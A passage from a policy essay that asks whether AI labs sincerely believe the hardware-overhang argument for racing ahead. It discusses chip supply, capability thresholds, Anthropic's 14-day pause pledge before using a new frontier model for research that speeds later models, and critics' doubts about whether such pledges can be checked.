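A company that believed the argument, rather than merely finding it convenient, would oppose faster growth in the chip supply, or at least refuse to pay for it. It would also want any limits on AI systems to be accompanied by limits on hardware. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's second essay shows that he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power. He also supports controls on chip exports to China, but those would not stop American companies from adding to the overhang.

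Such a company would also publish its estimate of x, saying, for instance, that it expects half of any speed-up to carry over and considers a late year worth three early ones. Outsiders could then check whether its leads shrink over time, and the company could say in advance what evidence would change its mind. OpenAI gave no figure for either quantity when it made the argument in 2023.

A developer that believed the overhang argument would welcome equally fast progress by its rivals. If the benefit comes from using up spare hardware before AGI arrives, it doesn't matter which company uses it. A developer that considers its own haste safe and a competitor's dangerous is relying instead on the claim that it is more careful.

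Finally, a company that sincerely believed the argument would say when it would stop rushing, because speed no longer helps once the late period has begun. It would have to say in advance what would mark the start of that period, since its models would probably be at their most profitable by then. The proposals of November 2026 come closer to this than anything in Altman's 2023 note. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to prove their safeguards before AI crosses each new threshold. Amodei wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds, but Diario TI notes that he doesn't suggest what they should be.

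Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a critic of the company, considers this almost worthless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models will follow once AI can improve itself, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations if companies could not do the delayed research in some other way.

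Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it originally planned to start training its next model, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. A promise to stop later has the same weakness if only the company that made it can tell whether the time to stop has come. Anthropic has agreed to accept outside evaluators with the right to publish what they find, and they could at least report whether it stopped.
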